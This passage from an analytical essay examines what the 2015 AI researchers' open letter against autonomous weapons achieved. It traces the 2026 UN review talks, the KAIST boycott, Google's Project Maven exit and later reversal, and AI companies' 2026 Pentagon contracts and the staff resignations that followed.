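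The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted countries to reach a binding agreement by the end of the year, but the expert group's chair had predicted in March that they would miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026). The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

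Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. An appeal from scientists could therefore persuade 100 governments without changing the result. It would have to persuade the major military powers, which, according to the letter, were likely to start an arms race.

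Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty elsewhere, as the expert group's chair warned they might. No single opponent could then block it, but it would not bind countries that stayed out. Meanwhile, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, so armies must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

The letter does not seem to have shaped the proposed rules either. Its signers wanted to ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, and Stop Killer Robots has a similar position. Both would decide which weapons to prohibit based on what they target and how well people can control them, rather than whether they are offensive. Stop Killer Robots also demands meaningful human control, but people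 were already debating that standard before July 2015.

So far there is no new law that could be credited to the letter. The Red Cross, the Secretary-General and a campaign that has worked full-time for many years have not obtained a treaty either, so the lack of one is not a particular failing of the letter.

### Would a ban work?

Critics of the letter mainly objected that nobody could enforce a ban and that a ban might prevent weapons more careful than human soldiers. Both objections were older than the letter. Ackerman had already opposed a preemptive ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, when Human Rights Watch proposed one.

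Gizmodo quotes his reply to the July letter, in which he wanted people to work on making armed robots ethical instead of banning them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in an essay listed by Georgia Tech (2015), called a ban premature because he thought such weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties and less property damage than human soldiers do.

Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He had supported the campaign for a ban in its early days but changed his mind. In his reply for The Conversation, Walsh listed Galliott's arguments, including the claims that no robot can really kill without human intervention and that armies already have weapons of the kind the letter would ban. If programming or launching a weapon counts as intervention, then no weapon is autonomous and a ban would cover nothing.

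On enforcement, Walsh pointed to the ban on blinding lasers and said that because of it, no arms company sells them. The precedent shows that countries can ban a weapon before it spreads, but autonomy can be a software setting rather than a distinct product like a blinding laser, so inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a sentry gun with both manual and automatic modes broke the rules. Enforcement looks harder still if, as the letter warned, the weapons need no rare materials. Mark Gubrud, a signer at the University of North Carolina, answered that the main danger came from the stockpiles of the great powers, not from small groups with a secret superweapon. If he was right, a ban that only states obeyed would still remove most of the danger, but it would need the agreement of the powers that opposed binding rules in 2026.

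Walsh had a better answer to the argument about careful weapons. He thought AI could identify targets more accurately while a person still decided whether to fire, which might prevent mistakes like the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This would provide much of the benefit Arkin hoped for without full autonomy. It would not help when an enemy jams communications or an attack is too fast for a person to respond, which is when armies have the most reason to want autonomous weapons.

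### The KAIST boycott and Project Maven

Russell told *Communications of the ACM* in 2015 that the letter committed its signers only to calling for a ban. He said someone could, in theory, argue for a ban and without contradiction develop AI weapons to defend their country against an unprovoked attack. Researchers who refused military work therefore did more than the letter asked.

The clearest example came in April 2018, when 50 researchers threatened to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). They were concerned that one of its research centers was developing autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company, and said they would stop collaborating with any part of the university. Belfield recounts that KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The university did not announce that it was canceling a project, so it is unclear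 whether the threat prevented anything.

Walsh organized the boycott, so its connection with the July letter is unusually direct. Contacts he made through the letter may have helped him find signers quickly. Humanitarian organizations could not have made the same threat because they had no joint research with KAIST to end.

The protest at Google was much bigger and had less to do with the July letter. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Belfield reports that 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project in April, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) puts the eventual number at roughly 4,000, with several resignations. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud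 contract. Zhang and colleagues later found broad support among machine learning researchers for Google's decision to leave Maven.

The Google protesters objected to work that a signer of the July letter could have accepted, since the letter had approved of some military uses of AI and analyzing footage is different from choosing and attacking targets. Belfield attributes the success of such protests to a shared culture and to the bargaining power employees had because companies were competing for a small number of AI specialists. He opens his paper with Demis Hassabis's advice that researchers should "vote with their feet" and not work with companies whose outcomes they disagree with. The letter may have contributed to that culture, but the employees' bargaining power came from the labor market.

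Their protest did not stop Maven, since Palantir and other contractors took over the work, but it made the Pentagon warier of Google for years. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes a March 2026 *New York Times* report that some officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a contract in 2018.

### Google's promise and its removal

Google's 2018 principles, which Turner quotes, ruled out AI for weapons meant mainly to hurt people or to help others hurt them. On 4 February 2025 the company removed that commitment and one on surveillance. The new version, which SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes, promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights.

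Hassabis announced the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. They wrote that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), and cited global competition for leadership in AI. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis added that powerful models were now widely available and that democratic values were under threat. He said he still did not think the world should have lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them".

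This is compatible with the July letter, at least on Russell's reading, because Hassabis could want a ban while his company worked with armies that were not bound by one. It is much harder to reconcile with the promise he obtained when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that it would not put the laboratory's technology to military use. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), the journalist Billy Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised on this. Hassabis replied, "No, I don't think so", and said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. But the 2018 principles had also named particular things Google would not do, and he had just helped to remove two of them.

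The 2014 promise shows that Hassabis objected to military uses of DeepMind's work more than a year before he signed the letter, so his signature reflected a position he already held. Signing did not stop him from abandoning much of that position a decade later.

DeepMind's staff noticed the change before Google announced it. In May 2024 about 200 of them, or 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that the company fired over two dozen employees that year after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

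### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. The companies' answers did not correspond to whether their founders had signed the July letter.

| Company | Connection with the July letter | Response to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis, who then ran its AI laboratory, had signed | Accepted "any lawful" use for classified work, with a statement that its models should not power autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
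| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, had signed | Accepted "any lawful" use |
| OpenAI | Musk helped to found it but later left | Accepted "any lawful" use, but said that it kept control of its safety systems |
| Anthropic | No founder among the signers named in the press release | Refused without guarantees against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance |

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other customers, and the company went to court. Anthropic did not object to all military work, and until recently had been a contractor on the work Google gave up in 2018. The limit it defended was close to the July letter's, but Anthropic did not exist in 2015, and there is no evidence that its leaders took this limit from the letter.

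Google signed its agreement on 27 April, shortly after more than 600 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports their argument that secrecy would prevent the company from knowing how the military used its models. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

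The contract probably does not secure this. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock said that "should not be used for" has no legal force, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each shot. The contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful military decisions. "Appropriate human oversight" has much the same weakness as "meaningful human control" had in 2015. Walsh said at the time that the letter's organizers left autonomy undefined to give diplomats room to bargain. Companies are now signing contracts that raise that question before diplomats have settled it.

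Google did not accept all weapons work. Turner, a research scientist who opposed the Pentagon deal from inside DeepMind, acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. He doubts such reviews can help with classified work, because the military would not tell the company which uses to review.

### Who resigned

Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind itself had all signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which went further than the July letter. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) argues that signers who thought the Pentagon deal was compatible with the pledge should have explained why, and that the others should have publicly renounced the pledge or resigned. Selling a general-purpose model to an army is arguably different from supporting a particular weapon,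 but Turner answers that Google had given up its ability to know or control which of these it was doing. His argument is more convincing where a military openly wants autonomous weapons, though neither the public nor Google can tell whether anyone has used Google's models in one.

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director also resigned that month over the company's military contracts. The research engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electrical grids, left in October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. That objection explains her decision well enough without an open letter from 2015.

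Dean's case is less clear. He signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March and left Google in August. Turner credits him with honoring his pledge but concedes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean left to start a company in which Google will invest, so his departure does not look like a break over principle. Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman at the same time and remained at Google.

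Turner also sought help from researchers outside the company. He writes that at a conference in Paris in February, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI supporting Anthropic's right to refuse, and the association promised to poll its members. Neither the statement nor the poll followed. Yoshua Bengio's office declined to make a statement and gave no reason. This is one disappointed campaigner's account, and Russell did tell the conference that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket". Still, Russell had helped write the July letter and had campaigned for a ban ever since. If even he did not intervene publicly in the contract dispute, it is not surprising that signing the letter had so little effect on what less committed researchers did.
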